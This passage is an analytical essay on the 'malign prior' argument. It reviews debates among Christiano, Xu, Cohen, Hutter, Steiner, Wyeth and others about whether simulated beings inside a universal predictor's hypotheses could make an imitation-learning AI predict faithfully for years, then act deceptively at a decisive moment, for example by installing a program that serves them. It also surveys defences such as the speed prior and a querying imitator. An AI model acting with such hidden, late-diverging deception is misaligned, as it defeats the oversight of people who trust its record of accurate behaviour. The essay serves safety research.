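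A more basic objection is that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a description of their effects as inputs. If the goal is to manufacture computers, and the available actions are keystrokes that send emails and move money, the routine returns a series of keystrokes. No computers get made unless something carries out those keystrokes. To act for itself, the routine would need to plan over different actions, namely writing values into the memory of the machine it runs on. Simulating a person's reasoning would not give it those inputs, because people do not plan in terms of writing values into memory.

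This reply works well for a planner whose plans stay in memory, like the one that models the tax inspector. But an imitator sends the emails that it predicts the accountant would send. Its planner works from the goals that the predictor has inferred, so its plans serve the accountant's goals as long as those inferences are correct. A predictor that was good at planning but poor at inferring goals could be dangerous. It might predict routine decisions well, because many goals lead to the same action, and then carry out a competent plan for the wrong goal in an unusual case.

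Sharing a planning routine also affects prior weights in the ideal case. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to describe human planning. If the plain model of the accountant did not include a planner, a rival model that pursued its own goal would need those extra bits, and its weight would be negligible. If the plain model already includes a planner, the rival can reuse it and needs extra bits only to specify the new goal and when to pursue it, which might take 40 bits. Yudkowsky's first step therefore makes such a rival far more probable than it would otherwise be, but a rival 40 bits longer than the plain model still has only about a trillionth of its weight.

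### Planning with limited computing power

Christiano has suggested testing which kind of planning a real system relies on by asking a language model to predict the outcome of a news story, and then asking it to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the second method gives better answers, much of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning, so its planning is mostly downstream. Christiano thought this was true of the language models of the early 2020s, because it was easier to get them to plan by having them imitate human planners than by giving them prediction problems that required planning. He expected that with enough further improvement, models would instead reason for themselves to predict people, and would gain almost nothing by copying human steps.

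Another participant in these discussions gave a reason why an upstream planner might appear before imitation became very accurate. A complete model of a brain is long and takes a lot of computation to run. An agent that reasoned about why people behave as they do, using knowledge of evolution and culture, might predict them well with a shorter program. An ideal predictor would eventually give more weight to the true model of the person, but a machine with limited computing power might not have that model among its hypotheses, so the agent could remain the best explanation available. A critic replied that running time may matter more than length in practice. Simple ways of reasoning to a good prediction tend to be slow, which would count against such an agent when computing time is limited.

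In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen describes abandoning the view that language models are unlikely to become dangerous agents because they merely simulate people. Gillen still thinks that a program that reproduced a person's actual thought processes would have that person's goals. But developers are not trying to build such a program, because it would be much less capable than the machines they want, which could do research at a superhuman level. Gillen argues that a machine can't overcome new obstacles unless it chooses its actions for their results.

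A reader objected that a system could be good at pursuing goals without having one fixed goal, since its goal might depend on the context. Gillen thought this would be unstable, because a person who goes after ice cream whenever they see it is less competent at everything else and will try to correct this once they notice it. The same pressure would push a capable AI towards consistent goals. But in an accurate imitator, the pressure would be only as strong as it was in the person, so an imitation of someone easily distracted by ice cream would stay distracted for as long as that person would have.

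## Could intelligent beings inside the hypotheses steer the predictions?

The planners discussed so far would arise as part of predicting a person. Paul Christiano's 2016 argument concerns planners with no natural connection to the person. They live in other universes, which enter the calculation only because the predictor considers every program, and they imitate the person to gain influence over whoever relies on the predictions.

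Christiano made the argument about the ideal predictor and regards it as only possibly correct for real AI systems. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on the web forum LessWrong, lists ten posts about the argument from 2018 to 2025. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives one of the most detailed versions.

### Universes as short programs

Xu's example is a predictor that has to forecast what a person will type next. One possible program simulates the person and the room they are in. Another simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the universe from its beginning and then finds the person in it. A fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and prints what they transmit.

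The larger simulations may need shorter programs. The universe may have begun in a state much easier to describe than a room with a person in it, and the prior has no penalty for the billions of years of computation that follow.

Xu uses an invented programming language to show how a seemingly wasteful, indirect program can be the shortest one. The language ignores any character outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. Writing a long program this way would make it ten times longer, so it is much shorter to write a single command that runs ordinary code and put the rest of the program after it in quotation marks. If the language had built-in safety features, nearly every short program would bypass them. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts a person's behaviour might simulate another universe whose inhabitants have aims of their own.

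Some rich universes have very short programs. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead, a simple rule about neighbouring cells determines each cell's next state, and programmers have written it in under a hundred bytes. Xu expects evolution to occur in many universes with simple laws, and the creatures it produces to control more and more of their surroundings over time. This is a conjecture, because the only intelligent life anyone has observed evolved in our own universe.

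### How the beings could send predictions

A program that simulates a universe must also have a rule, called the universe's output channel, for turning events there into printed symbols. In the Game of Life, the rule might be to print the state of one particular cell every thousand steps. Xu's example for our universe is a program that, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. People who knew this rule could choose what the program printed by moving the iron. This rule is too complicated to have much weight, but a universe's inhabitants could work out which rules are simplest and take control of the places that determine their output.

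The beings would appear long after their universe began, so they could not use a channel that started printing at once. But a program can specify a very late starting time in few bits if the number has a short description. A participant in a 2018 discussion suggested that the program could also wait for a pattern that would never occur naturally. The beings could then think for as long as they liked before creating the pattern. The plain model of the accountant has a similar problem, since a program that simulates our universe must skip billions of years before the accountant's first letter.

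In Christiano's account, the beings look for universes in which someone relies on a universal predictor for important decisions. They choose one of these cases at random and transmit the data that the predictor there will see. For an imitator, the data are the demonstrator's recorded actions and the messages that prompted them.

The beings don't need to know whether they have chosen the right record. Suppose they choose among 1,024 records, one of which is the accountant's. The hypothesis then gives the accountant's record 1/1,024 of the probability it would have if the beings always chose that record, which is a penalty of ten bits. Once Bayesian updating on the data has ruled out the other 1,023 records, the hypothesis predicts the accountant as well as the beings can simulate them.

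### Why the beings would wait

Xu's example of a decision worth influencing is which program to write and run next. If the beings could get a machine to write an AI that served their interests, they would in effect have entered our universe. They might get a chance to do this when somebody asked the accountant's machine to set up new payment software, but a machine that imitated an engineer at an AI company would be a much better target.

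If the beings sent a false prediction while the accountant was still at work, the accountant's real action would refute it, and they would lose their influence without gaining anything. They therefore have a reason to predict accurately until a false prediction would change something they care about. This makes their hypothesis a late-diverging one, so ten years of perfect forecasts would not be evidence against it.

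One objection is that a program that predicts correctly for a time and then misbehaves must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. This is true of the switching hypothesis in the yes-or-no example, but Xu replies that a malign program contains the laws of a universe and an output rule, not an instruction to switch. The inhabitants of that universe decide to be accurate first and deceptive later. Christiano points out that if only one civilization in a thousand would adopt this plan, picking out such a civilization adds about ten bits to the program's length.

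The beings' position improves when the machine takes over, because the person no longer supplies the correct action. Suppose a malign hypothesis has 0.1% of the weight at the decisive step. It gives a harmful action a probability of 1, and all the other hypotheses give it 1 in 10,000. The machine then takes the action with a probability of about 0.0011. If it does, and it treats its own actions as evidence about the person, the malign hypothesis's weight rises to 91%, and the beings control most of what the machine does next. An imitator that treats its actions as interventions would leave the weight at 0.1%, but if the action was to install a program, the beings might not need to influence any later actions.

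### Could they know where to send a message, and to whom?

In 2021, Michael Cohen argued that the beings could not know what their universe outputs. He considered a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The machine simulates the universe on its work tapes and writes the results to an output tape that it can never read. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the inhabitants could not discover its contents by experiment. In one of Cohen's examples, the machine has 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 1, write a 0 or do nothing. That makes more than 10 to the power of 38 possible output rules, and the beings would have no evidence to choose between them.

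Christiano agreed that the beings would have to guess, but he thought they had a large advantage over the plain model. That model needs an output rule that reads one particular object on Earth, such as a camera or the accountant's keyboard, which nobody designed to be easy for simple rules to find. The beings could build things that are easy to find, perhaps by arranging matter in star-sized clumps or producing energies that occur nowhere else in their universe. They could also use many such signals at once.

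Cohen also pointed out that for every machine that writes a 1 in some circumstance, there is an equally simple one that writes a 0, which might seem to prevent the beings from pushing the next symbol in either direction. Christiano answered that they send the whole record followed by the false prediction. If the output rule reverses every symbol, it reverses the record too, and the hypothesis fails almost immediately. Wherever the record comes out correctly, the false prediction comes out as intended. This reply seems to me to settle the point, and the two men went on to compare estimates of how many bits each step would require.

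The beings must also work out which predictors exist. Christiano imagined a civilization that spends a billion billion years on the problem, simulating vast numbers of other civilizations to learn which models of computation those civilizations use to measure simplicity and what decisions they face. If the beings' own physics turned out to be a Turing machine with only 22 states, they might suspect that their universe mattered mainly as a hypothesis in somebody else's prior.

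Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, lists the conditions this places on the beings' universe. It must have a short program, produce intelligent life fairly early and contain enough accessible computing power for many simulations. Its inhabitants must care about worlds they can never visit, and they may have to coordinate with beings in other universes who have the same plan. The predictor's universe must also be computable, and preferably simple, because the beings would need far more simulations to include a complex one. Any of these conditions could fail in a given universe. But the predictor's list contains every computable universe, and Xu stresses that one sufficiently simple universe that meets the conditions is enough for the argument.

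### Would they bother?

Cohen and Hutter doubt that intelligent beings would choose this project. The beings would have to not mind that it would use a lot of resources and probably fail, and that they could never check whether it had worked.

Christiano accepts that the beings would never get any feedback, but thinks the attempt could use only a tiny fraction of their resources. They could use even less on average by choosing at random whether to act, with only a 1% chance of acting, which would lower the weight of their hypothesis by about seven bits. Cohen objected that choosing at random between two plans cannot be better than following the better plan. Christiano replied that the beings' influence is not proportional to how often they act. If their hypothesis had 1,000 times the weight of the plain model, they would control 99.9% of the forecast. Acting half the time would still give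 them 99.8%, and acting 1% of the time would give them 91%. This reply depends on their hypothesis starting with much more weight. If the two hypotheses began with equal weight, acting 1% of the time would give the beings only about 1% of the forecast.

Cohen also thought the beings would fear ending their own world. If they believed that someone was simulating them to get accurate predictions, a false prediction might cause the simulation to stop, and most of them would rather carry on as usual. Christiano answered that nobody needs to be running their universe. The universal prior is a mathematical object, and its users may only be reasoning about what the beings would do. An error would reduce the hypothesis's weight but not destroy anyone.

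That answer leaves it unclear why the beings would try to influence us. If no signal passes from their universe to ours, they can influence us only through somebody's conclusions about what they would choose. Decision theorists disagree about whether this kind of connection gives anyone a reason to act. Christiano said that the argument fails if no beings reason this way, and that his main remaining uncertainty was whether any civilization would be motivated to try.

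Rival civilizations might also cancel out each other's influence, since they would want different things. Xu replies that few of them would be both simple enough to matter and interested in the same decision. If a hundred equally influential universes did compete, each could act with a probability of 1% and expect a hundredth of the gains, or they might reach a bargain.

However, the beings may have nobody to deceive. People who find the argument convincing will refuse to rely on a universal predictor, and if other civilizations reason the same way, the beings gain nothing by interfering. The blogger nostalgebraist reached a similar conclusion in 2024, arguing that the beings also have to work out what kind of universe they live in. Widespread manipulation would make that harder for them too, so they would all be better off if none of them did it. Xu notes that this protection fails if some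 civilization starts using the predictor before noticing the danger. A civilization with enormous computing power might do so on the day it discovered the method.

### Can the beings out-think an ideal predictor?

Nostalgebraist also objected that the beings seem to need more computing power than they could have. The universal predictor is uncomputable, but the beings live in a universe that a program can simulate, so they cannot simulate a world in which somebody uses the predictor.

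The beings could simulate worlds in which people use practical approximations to Solomonoff induction. But people with limited time would prefer a method that favours fast programs, and a program that computes the history of a universe before it prints anything useful is extremely slow. On this view, the beings can study practical predictors but have hardly any influence over them. They can influence the ideal predictor, but they cannot work out what it will do.

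The beings face a further problem if the predictor they simulate includes their own universe among its hypotheses. The simulation then contains a copy of them that runs more slowly than they do. By the time the copy reaches the moment when they must choose their output, that moment has already passed for them. They might avoid this by reasoning about the future instead of simulating it, but they would then need a reliable forecast of another world's distant future.

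More generally, nostalgebraist argued that if one candidate in a search understands the whole search well enough to steer it, the searcher could drop the other candidates and consult that one. Christiano's argument depends on a gap between the power needed to run the predictor and the power needed to understand it well enough to influence it.

One participant in the discussion thought such gaps were common, and gave the example of an expert on a panel of ten who can guess how a government decides which advisers to trust, and exploit this without building a copy of the government. A critic pointed out that the other nine experts can do the same, so each must also predict the rest. The participant answered that this makes it a game, and people can play games well even though each player has to think about the others. Someone else compared the problem to a geometry puzzle in which each player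 knows different measurements of a pyramid. A skilled player can work out, without simulating anyone's mind, which players can calculate the volume.

Nostalgebraist still doubted that one could ignore the remaining error in the beings' knowledge of the predictor. In aerodynamics, a theory that leaves out the very thin layer of air next to a wing gives badly wrong answers about how the wing behaves. The error might matter as much here, because each simulated world would contain a cruder approximation than the one outside it. The reply was that chess programs can play well even when they treat moves beyond a certain depth as random. Nobody in the discussion produced a formal model to show which comparison is right.

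Imitation makes part of the beings' task easier. While the machine is only watching, they have to predict the accountant, which a simulation can do if the accountant's behaviour is computable. They don't have to calculate the mixture's forecasts. Once the machine takes over, the history depends on the machine's own random draws from an uncomputable distribution. But an accurate imitator would at first act much as the accountant would have, so the beings could keep simulating the accountant and try to steer the predictions early. If they waited for years, their picture of the machine's situation would become less reliable.

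The beings inside the hypotheses would still have to discover that somebody has an ideal predictor, and they could not simulate one at work. At best, they could simulate a civilization that seemed likely to obtain one and guess the rest.

### Does the argument need Solomonoff induction?

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without the programs and output channels. He imagines an honest, superintelligent oracle that predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity asks it whether, ten years from now, the president will approve of having gone to war with a neighbouring alien civilization or of having given in to its demands. Ordinary evidence favours war. But the oracle reasons that other civilizations could easily simulate millions of oracles at moments like this, so it is probably in a simulation, and that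 the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to ours. It concludes that they would show it a satisfied president only if humanity gave in, so it predicts that the president will approve of giving in but not of war.

Matolcsi thinks the problem lies more in the question than in the oracle. A correct decision matters far more in the real world than in a brief simulation, so people should weigh each possibility by its importance as well as its probability. He doubts that any of this will matter in practice in the medium term. His version also fits an imitator less well, because an imitator predicts a person's next action, not whether the results will please anyone. An imitator would go wrong this way only if it predicted that simulators would replace the accountant's action with their own.

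In a review of Xu's essay, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that the danger extends to any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and can work out which kinds of universe and civilization are common. Such a reasoner has to explain why its data come from this particular viewpoint, and one explanation is that somebody chose that viewpoint.

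A similar consideration changed Wyeth's mind in 2025. He had thought that if a sound method of prediction gave the simulators substantial probability, people should too, so there was nothing malign about it. He then realised that Solomonoff induction does not assume it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Its prior allows for data from anywhere, even the inside of a star. It therefore gives data from a decision-maker's desk too low a probability, and favours hypotheses that explain such data by positing beings with an interest in decision-makers. Wyeth compares this to inferring from one's own existence as a thinking being that a thinking being created the universe. He concluded that the argument had no obvious logical flaw, but guessed that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

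One reader suggested that a sensible agent could protect itself by refusing to act on such beliefs, since the beings would then have no reason to create them. Another answered that an agent needs beliefs to make any decision, and that a malign hypothesis looks to the agent like any other belief about the world. Even if this defence worked, an imitator could not use it, because it draws its actions from the mixture and never decides whether to act on a forecast.

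## Would such hypotheses outweigh the plain model of a person?

The beings inside a hypothesis can steer an imitator only if their hypothesis has a large share of the weight at the decisive moment. If they have copied the accountant's record without a mistake, their hypothesis fits the data as well as a plain model of the accountant does. The ratio of the two weights then depends only on the lengths of the two programs, as it does for any rival that diverges late. Nobody has written either program, so both sides of the dispute estimate the lengths piece by piece.

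### Two sums

The plain model is a program that simulates our universe and prints the accountant's record:

cost of the plain model = laws and starting state of our universe + a rule for finding and reading this record.

Christiano expects the second part to be long. In 2016 he gave the example of a program that prints a camera's data. It has to describe how the camera works and how it moves through space, and pick out one spot in an enormous universe. The accountant's letters are magnetic patterns on a disk in an office on a moving planet, so the rule for reading them would be no easier to write. One participant in the debate thought a few hundred bits would be enough to specify a place in the observable universe, with another hundred or so for the moment in time. The number could be much larger in a quantum universe, where the program may also have to specify one of many possible histories.

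The malign model has a longer list:

cost of the malign model = a universe that produces intelligent life + an output rule that its inhabitants guess and control + the chance that they carry out the plan + the chance that they choose this record.

A chance of 1 in 1,024 counts as ten bits. Everything except the choice of record is the malign model's overhead. Both models also need bits for random events, such as a coin toss that decided which bill the accountant paid first, but they need the same number, so these bits cancel.

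### The anthropic update

The malign model can outweigh the plain model only if the beings' choice of record takes fewer bits to specify than our universe and the rule for reading it. Christiano argues that it would. The plain models spread their weight over every place that a rule could read, including the inside of a star, whereas the beings would copy only records that somebody will use for an important decision. He remarks that a camera guiding a robot's decisions is more important than other places on Earth, but no simpler. If one possible record in a quadrillion is worth influencing, ignoring the others saves about 50 bits.

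This saving is called the anthropic update, after anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that somebody is there to observe. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* adds two more savings. The beings can concentrate on predictors whose universal machine gives the beings' own universe a short program. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a machine, which saves 20 to 30 bits. The beings can also concentrate on important decisions, which saves another ten bits if one decision in a thousand is important.

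The comparison then becomes

weight of the malign model ÷ weight of the plain model = 2 to the power of (saving − overhead), where saving = log₂ [q(x) / p(x)].

Here q(x) is the chance that the beings choose the record x, and p(x) is the weight that plain models give it. Christiano argues that the saving is positive on average, using a standard result about forecasting. If q matches how often each record reaches an important predictor, no other distribution can give those records a higher average log probability.

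That result does not establish how large the saving is, and the published guesses about overhead lead to opposite conclusions. Christiano guessed that the beings might start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight, which implies an overhead of at most 20 or 30 bits. Xu allowed about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, for a Game of Life universe with a suitable starting pattern and output rule, within a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The savings above come to 80 or 90 bits if they don't overlap. With an overhead of 30 bits, the malign model would therefore have at least a million billion times the plain model's weight, but with 128 bits it would have less than a hundred-billionth of the plain model's weight, even if the beings were certain to carry out the plan.

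### Steiner's count

Charlie Steiner, in a 2022 essay listed in the index *Malign Prior Arguments*, at first thought the prior was fairly harmless. He expected the complicated worlds that could be targets to far outnumber the simple worlds that could manipulate them. He changed his mind after estimating the sum for each kind of world.

In Steiner's count, most of the items were roughly equal for the two models, except the code that picks out one person. The plain model has to distinguish that person from everyone similar in our universe, while the malign model has to distinguish them only from other people who use Solomonoff induction, but across all universes.

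The result therefore depends on how many people use the predictor. Suppose it takes 300 bits to pick out the accountant from all the similar people in our universe. (Steiner expected the real figure to be far larger, because quantum events multiply the possible observers.) If only one of these people ever uses an ideal predictor, the beings need almost no bits to find that person once they have specified our universe, so they save about 300. If all of them use one, the beings save nothing and still have their overhead. The person most at risk is the first in a universe to find an ideal predictor and trust it with a very important decision.

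Steiner was about 85% confident that the prior is malign, but regarded this mostly as a curiosity. Nobody has an ideal predictor, and he argued that practical methods do not respond to hypotheses they cannot simulate. He also thought it would be very hard to use abstract reasoning to work out what the beings wanted without running their universe.

### Finding the record and guessing the channel

Cohen and Hutter think Christiano's argument goes wrong at the start, where he treats the difficulty of locating the data as a weakness of the plain model that leaves room for a shorter rival. The beings also have to choose one location in one important world, and Cohen and Hutter argue that, for the same reason, the beings are unlikely to choose the accountant's desk.

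In the 2021 exchange with Cohen, Christiano answered that the relevant number of bits is the logarithm of the number of predictions the beings want to influence. If there are 2^200 of them, choosing one takes 200 bits, however awkward the accountant's disk is to read, because the beings can look at the simulated office and see which record matters. The two positions are compatible, because the bits needed for the beings' choice equal the bits needed to locate the record in full minus the anthropic saving. Cohen and Hutter are right that the beings' model still needs bits to locate the record, but this defeats the malign model only if the saving is smaller than the overhead.

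Choosing fewer targets would not help the beings on average. A civilization that targets a random 1/128 of the records saves seven bits if the accountant's record is among them. But only one such civilization in 128 will have chosen that record, which adds the seven bits back.

Cohen's objection that the beings have to guess their output rule can also be expressed in bits. However clever they are, their best guess is right only with the probability the prior assigns to it. Christiano replied that they can ignore the many rules they cannot influence and use the most likely of the rest, whereas the plain model depends on one particular rule.

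For example, suppose that, within a given universe, the rule that reads one particular disk has a probability of 2 to the −90, and the most likely rule that a civilization could control has one of 2 to the −40. The civilization's guess will almost certainly be wrong, but it is a million billion times more likely to be right than the rule for the disk. This 50-bit advantage has to outweigh the malign model's other disadvantages.

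Cohen conceded that the beings know their output is probably simple relative to their world, so if they write a long message somewhere, the message becomes slightly more likely to appear in the output. He still thought this would give them very little control.

### A program that leaves the beings out

Cohen and Hutter's main reply is that the predictor does not need the beings. If the beings would choose records from some distribution over important and exploitable worlds, a program could sample from that distribution directly. It would get the whole anthropic saving without containing inhabitants who might send a false prediction.

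The following table compares the three models using invented numbers. The plain model takes 1,300 bits, 400 to describe our universe and 900 to find and read the record. The malign model has an overhead of 160 bits, with 100 for its universe, 40 for the output rule and 20 for the decision to carry out the plan. The direct sampler needs 70 bits to define an important world and draw one.

| Anthropic saving (bits) | Plain model | Malign model | Direct sampler | Most weight |
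|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,300 | 1,420 | 1,330 | Plain model |
| 100 | 1,300 | 1,360 | 1,270 | Direct sampler |
| 160 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,210 | Direct sampler |
| 220 | 1,300 | 1,240 | 1,150 | Direct sampler |

In the last row, the malign model has a billion billion times the plain model's weight, as Christiano's argument would suggest. But the direct sampler is 90 bits shorter still, and it predicts what the real accountant would do. A larger saving would not help the malign model against the direct sampler, because both get the same saving. Which of the two has more weight depends on whether the malign model's overhead is longer than the direct sampler's definition of an important world. If that definition took 180 bits instead of 70, the direct sampler in the last row would be 1,260 bits long, and the malign model would have a million times its weight.

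A participant in a 2018 discussion had already suggested that any description of why a record is important should itself provide a way to find the record. Christiano asked how many bits it would take to specify that people's predictions about a record, made with the universal prior, are very important. A program cannot use the English word "important", so it has to define a prediction, a decision and what is at stake, and identify the prior that people in each world are using. Christiano thought specifying a universal prior inside itself would take far more bits than specifying a universe with intelligent life.

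Cohen replied that the beings face the same difficulty, because they need a universe in which general-purpose computers can exist. He expected universes that organize themselves into simple computations to be at least as common as universes that produce life. Neither side has a proof. The question is hard because a short program can produce things that would take a very long program to define directly. The program for the Game of Life, for example, contains no definition of a decision, yet any intelligent creatures that evolved there would have the concept.

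Cohen and Hutter add that if the malign explanation were simpler, people should believe it about their own experience too. This argument is less convincing because, as Wyeth came to see, the universal prior does not assume that its data come from an observer. People already assume this, so supposing that the beings exist explains much less for them.

### Where the exchange stops

In the 2021 exchange, Cohen eventually estimated a range for each part of the sum. Each range is his 50% interval for the figure he would give after another hour's thought.

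| Requirement | Estimate (bits) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent life emerges | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not started printing by then | 18 | 10–30 |
| The beings correctly guess an output rule they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to transmit important records | 15 | 8–35 |
| They later decide to deceive | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for the malign model** | **96** | |
| **Direct sampler** | **30** | 18–100 |

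The comparison leaves out the bits needed to pick the accountant's record out of the important ones, because both hypotheses need the same number. On these estimates, the direct sampler is 66 bits shorter than the malign model, so it has about 70 billion billion times the weight.

Christiano questioned the 20 bits for the two decisions, which imply that only one civilization in a million would try to influence the prior. He found this surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible". Cohen explained that the last five bits reflected his belief that 31 out of 32 civilizations that tried to control their output would be trying to keep their simulation running, and so would never deceive anyone.

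Christiano's other objection concerned the first three rows. He proposed replacing them with a program that searches many universes for signals that beings like these would create. It might look for the sequence that appears most often, or for a message in the highest-energy experiments. The beings would then only have to make something conspicuous. Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits, and he had already lowered his estimate for guessing the output rule from 40 bits to 25. But he tentatively thought that a program searching for the beings' messages and one searching for important data would differ in length by only 8 to 15 bits.

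Even a difference that small could reverse the result. Suppose the search for messages takes 15 bits, half of the 30 that Cohen estimated for the direct sampler. Adding the 20 bits for the two decisions brings the malign model to 35 bits, which gives it 1/32 of the direct sampler's weight. But Christiano also noted that a search for signals that occur mostly when beings make them on purpose would find civilizations that had already decided to transmit. This could remove most of the 15 bits for that decision. If it removed all of them, the malign model would take 20 bits and have about a thousand times the direct sampler's weight.

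At the end of the thread, Cohen asks why Christiano thinks searching for messages is so much simpler than searching for important data. One difficulty for Christiano is that conspicuous things also occur naturally. The highest-energy event in a universe might be an explosion long before life appeared, and a program would need extra bits to skip it. In their 2025 paper, Cohen and Hutter again claim that the direct sampler is much simpler, but they do not discuss a search for messages. They report that in more recent conversation with Christiano they "struggled to get clarity" on a different point, how many bits it takes to locate the data.

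### Does it help to try harder, or to run more simulations?

A critic in another 2018 discussion argued that the beings would have to do a lot of computation for very little influence, since they would be competing with many similar civilizations. Christiano replied that if few civilizations try to manipulate the prior, each one that does gets a lot of influence, which gives others a reason to join. So the influence each one gets becomes small only once manipulators already hold most of the weight.

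This reply could reduce the number of bits needed to specify the decision to carry out the plan, but it doesn't change the number needed to specify the beings' universe or their output rule. If those two requirements make the malign model 60 bits longer than the plain model of a person, the beings would have almost no influence even if every civilization took part, so the incentive to join that Christiano describes would never arise.

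Wei Dai proposed a version in which the beings' universe has the same laws as ours but a different starting state. A civilization there runs a trillion simulations of our world and interferes with some of them at crucial moments. He argued that each simulation would have about as much weight as the real world, so together they would far outweigh it. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth replied that a trillion simulations do not give the beings a trillion times the weight they would have with one, because picking out one simulation among a trillion takes 40 bits, which cancels the effect of their number.

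Wyeth also noted that the program must specify when the beings interfere. There are few short descriptions, so few moments can have one. At most 1,023 of the first million steps in a record can be described in fewer than ten bits. If the beings interfere only at such moments, and the real data keep arriving, the predictor should eventually learn that nobody is interfering. Wyeth thought this could take many years, with the risk concentrated around important moments.

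Matolcsi prefers to count simulations and considers the bit count a distraction. He finds it odd to give a moment more weight because it is easy to describe. A friend who accepts this weighting told him that people's souls must have benefited when humanity created the hottest object in the known universe, since their experiences became easier to point to. A reasoner who counted simulations could still worry about manipulation even if the hypotheses involving the beings took more bits than the plain model of a person. But a universal predictor weights hypotheses by program length, so its forecasts depend on the bit count.

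### Are records of human actions easier to capture?

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a case close to imitation. People ask a predictor what data a person in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. The answer influences what the people asking do next, so the beings would want to control this kind of prediction.

Camera footage and typed letters are both stored as patterns on a disk, so the plain model needs a similar rule to read either. The main difference is that most footage never affects an important decision, whereas an imitator uses its record to choose every action. The beings are therefore more likely to target records of human actions, which increases the anthropic saving. If the plain model is the only rival, this makes such records easier to capture than ordinary footage. The direct sampler gets the same saving, so the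 comparison with it doesn't change.

The messages that an imitator receives make the beings' task somewhat harder. While the accountant is working, the beings can simulate the incoming messages along with the replies. After the machine takes over, its random choices affect what people write to it, so to respond correctly for long, the malign program would need another rule that delivers each real message to a place where the beings could notice it. Christiano had thought less about predictors with inputs, but said he would be surprised if they changed his conclusion. Beings who wanted lasting control would need the extra rule, which adds to the overhead, but they could do without it if a single false prediction were enough.

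Steiner's count also depends on the number of imitators. If millions of offices used ideal imitators, the beings would need more bits to single out one accountant. The first imitator of a leading AI engineer would be much easier to single out.

### Whose bits?

All these estimates depend on the choice of universal machine, which *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes as a long-standing open question with no answer in sight. Changing the machine can easily alter the lengths by more than the amounts in dispute. Xu reports that programs for the Game of Life take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes in different programming languages. The gap between the shortest and the longest is 720 bits, more than ten times the 66 bits between Cohen's two totals.

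*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that predictors with different machines converge as they see more data, but this does not help before the decisive moment. Choosing an unusual machine is not obviously a defence either, because some universe will have a short program on almost any machine, and Xu expects the beings in that universe to concentrate on predictors that use that machine.

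### Changing the prior

Several proposals would alter the weights directly. Xu discusses the speed prior, which adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of a program's running time, so each doubling of the running time adds about one bit. A universe that runs for 10^100 steps before its inhabitants transmit anything would have a penalty of about 332 bits, while a compact model of the accountant that needed 10^15 steps would have a penalty of about 50 bits. The plain model that simulates our universe from the beginning would also be penalised for its long running time, so a compact and perhaps less accurate model of the accountant would probably receive the most weight.

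Xu warns that a universe with very fast inhabitants might still dominate. He also cites an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that fast programs can be malign. A program can save time by searching for another program to make the predictions, and that second program might have its own aims.

Another proposal is to use precise historical data to choose the predictor's universal machine. Beings who could not simulate that history in detail would not know which predictors favoured their universe, so they would lose the 20 to 30 bits that Xu attributes to this knowledge. That might not be enough, because if the total saving fell from 90 bits to 60, it would still exceed an overhead of 30.

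Designers could also build the anthropic update into the prior. Christiano limited his claim to the ordinary universal prior, which does not include this update. If the machine had a built-in command for sampling important worlds, the direct sampler would need only a few bits, and the malign model would be behind by nearly its whole overhead. The designers would still have to define an important prediction correctly. If their definition left out the accountant's record, the plain model would not benefit.

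Kosoy doubts that a penalty on running time would solve the problem. She thinks malign hypotheses have an advantage because they need fewer bits for bridge rules, which connect events in a world to the data the machine receives. A robust defence would probably require abandoning hypotheses that refer directly to the machine's own observations and actions.

One commenter on Wyeth's essay preferred to limit both the length and the running time of the programs. The resulting predictor is computable, and its total error is at most that of any efficient program on its list plus that program's length in bits. Another commenter objected that the time limit would probably exclude any simulation of our own universe, so the remaining programs need not describe the world at all. One of them could have goals and still satisfy the error bound, because it could predict accurately for years and make false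 predictions only when they served those goals.

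## Can an imitator be designed so that bad hypotheses do little harm?

Changing the prior weakens malign hypotheses before the machine sees any data. A designer can also keep the weights the same and change how the machine acts on them. When its hypotheses disagree, a cautious machine could ask the person it imitates what to do instead of drawing an action from the mixture.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm that decides when to hand a choice to the demonstrator. The demonstrator's share of the turns shrinks toward zero, whereas Ortega's turn-taking scheme requires the demonstrator to keep a share forever. The algorithm also works for tasks that never restart, such as managing a sales relationship, which can't begin again after the client is offended. Earlier theorems about imitation learning assumed that tasks restart,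 as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash.

### The querying imitator

At each step, the machine does the following:

1. It weighs its hypotheses about the demonstrator by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator actually chose.
2. It ranks them by posterior weight and keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The builders choose α, which is a small number.
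3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives.
4. It draws an action with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the probability left over the machine hands the choice to the demonstrator, which is a query.

Suppose the accountant's imitator has to pay an invoice or hold it, α is 0.1, and three hypotheses remain.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Share of the weight down to its rank | Probability of paying | Probability of holding |
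|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

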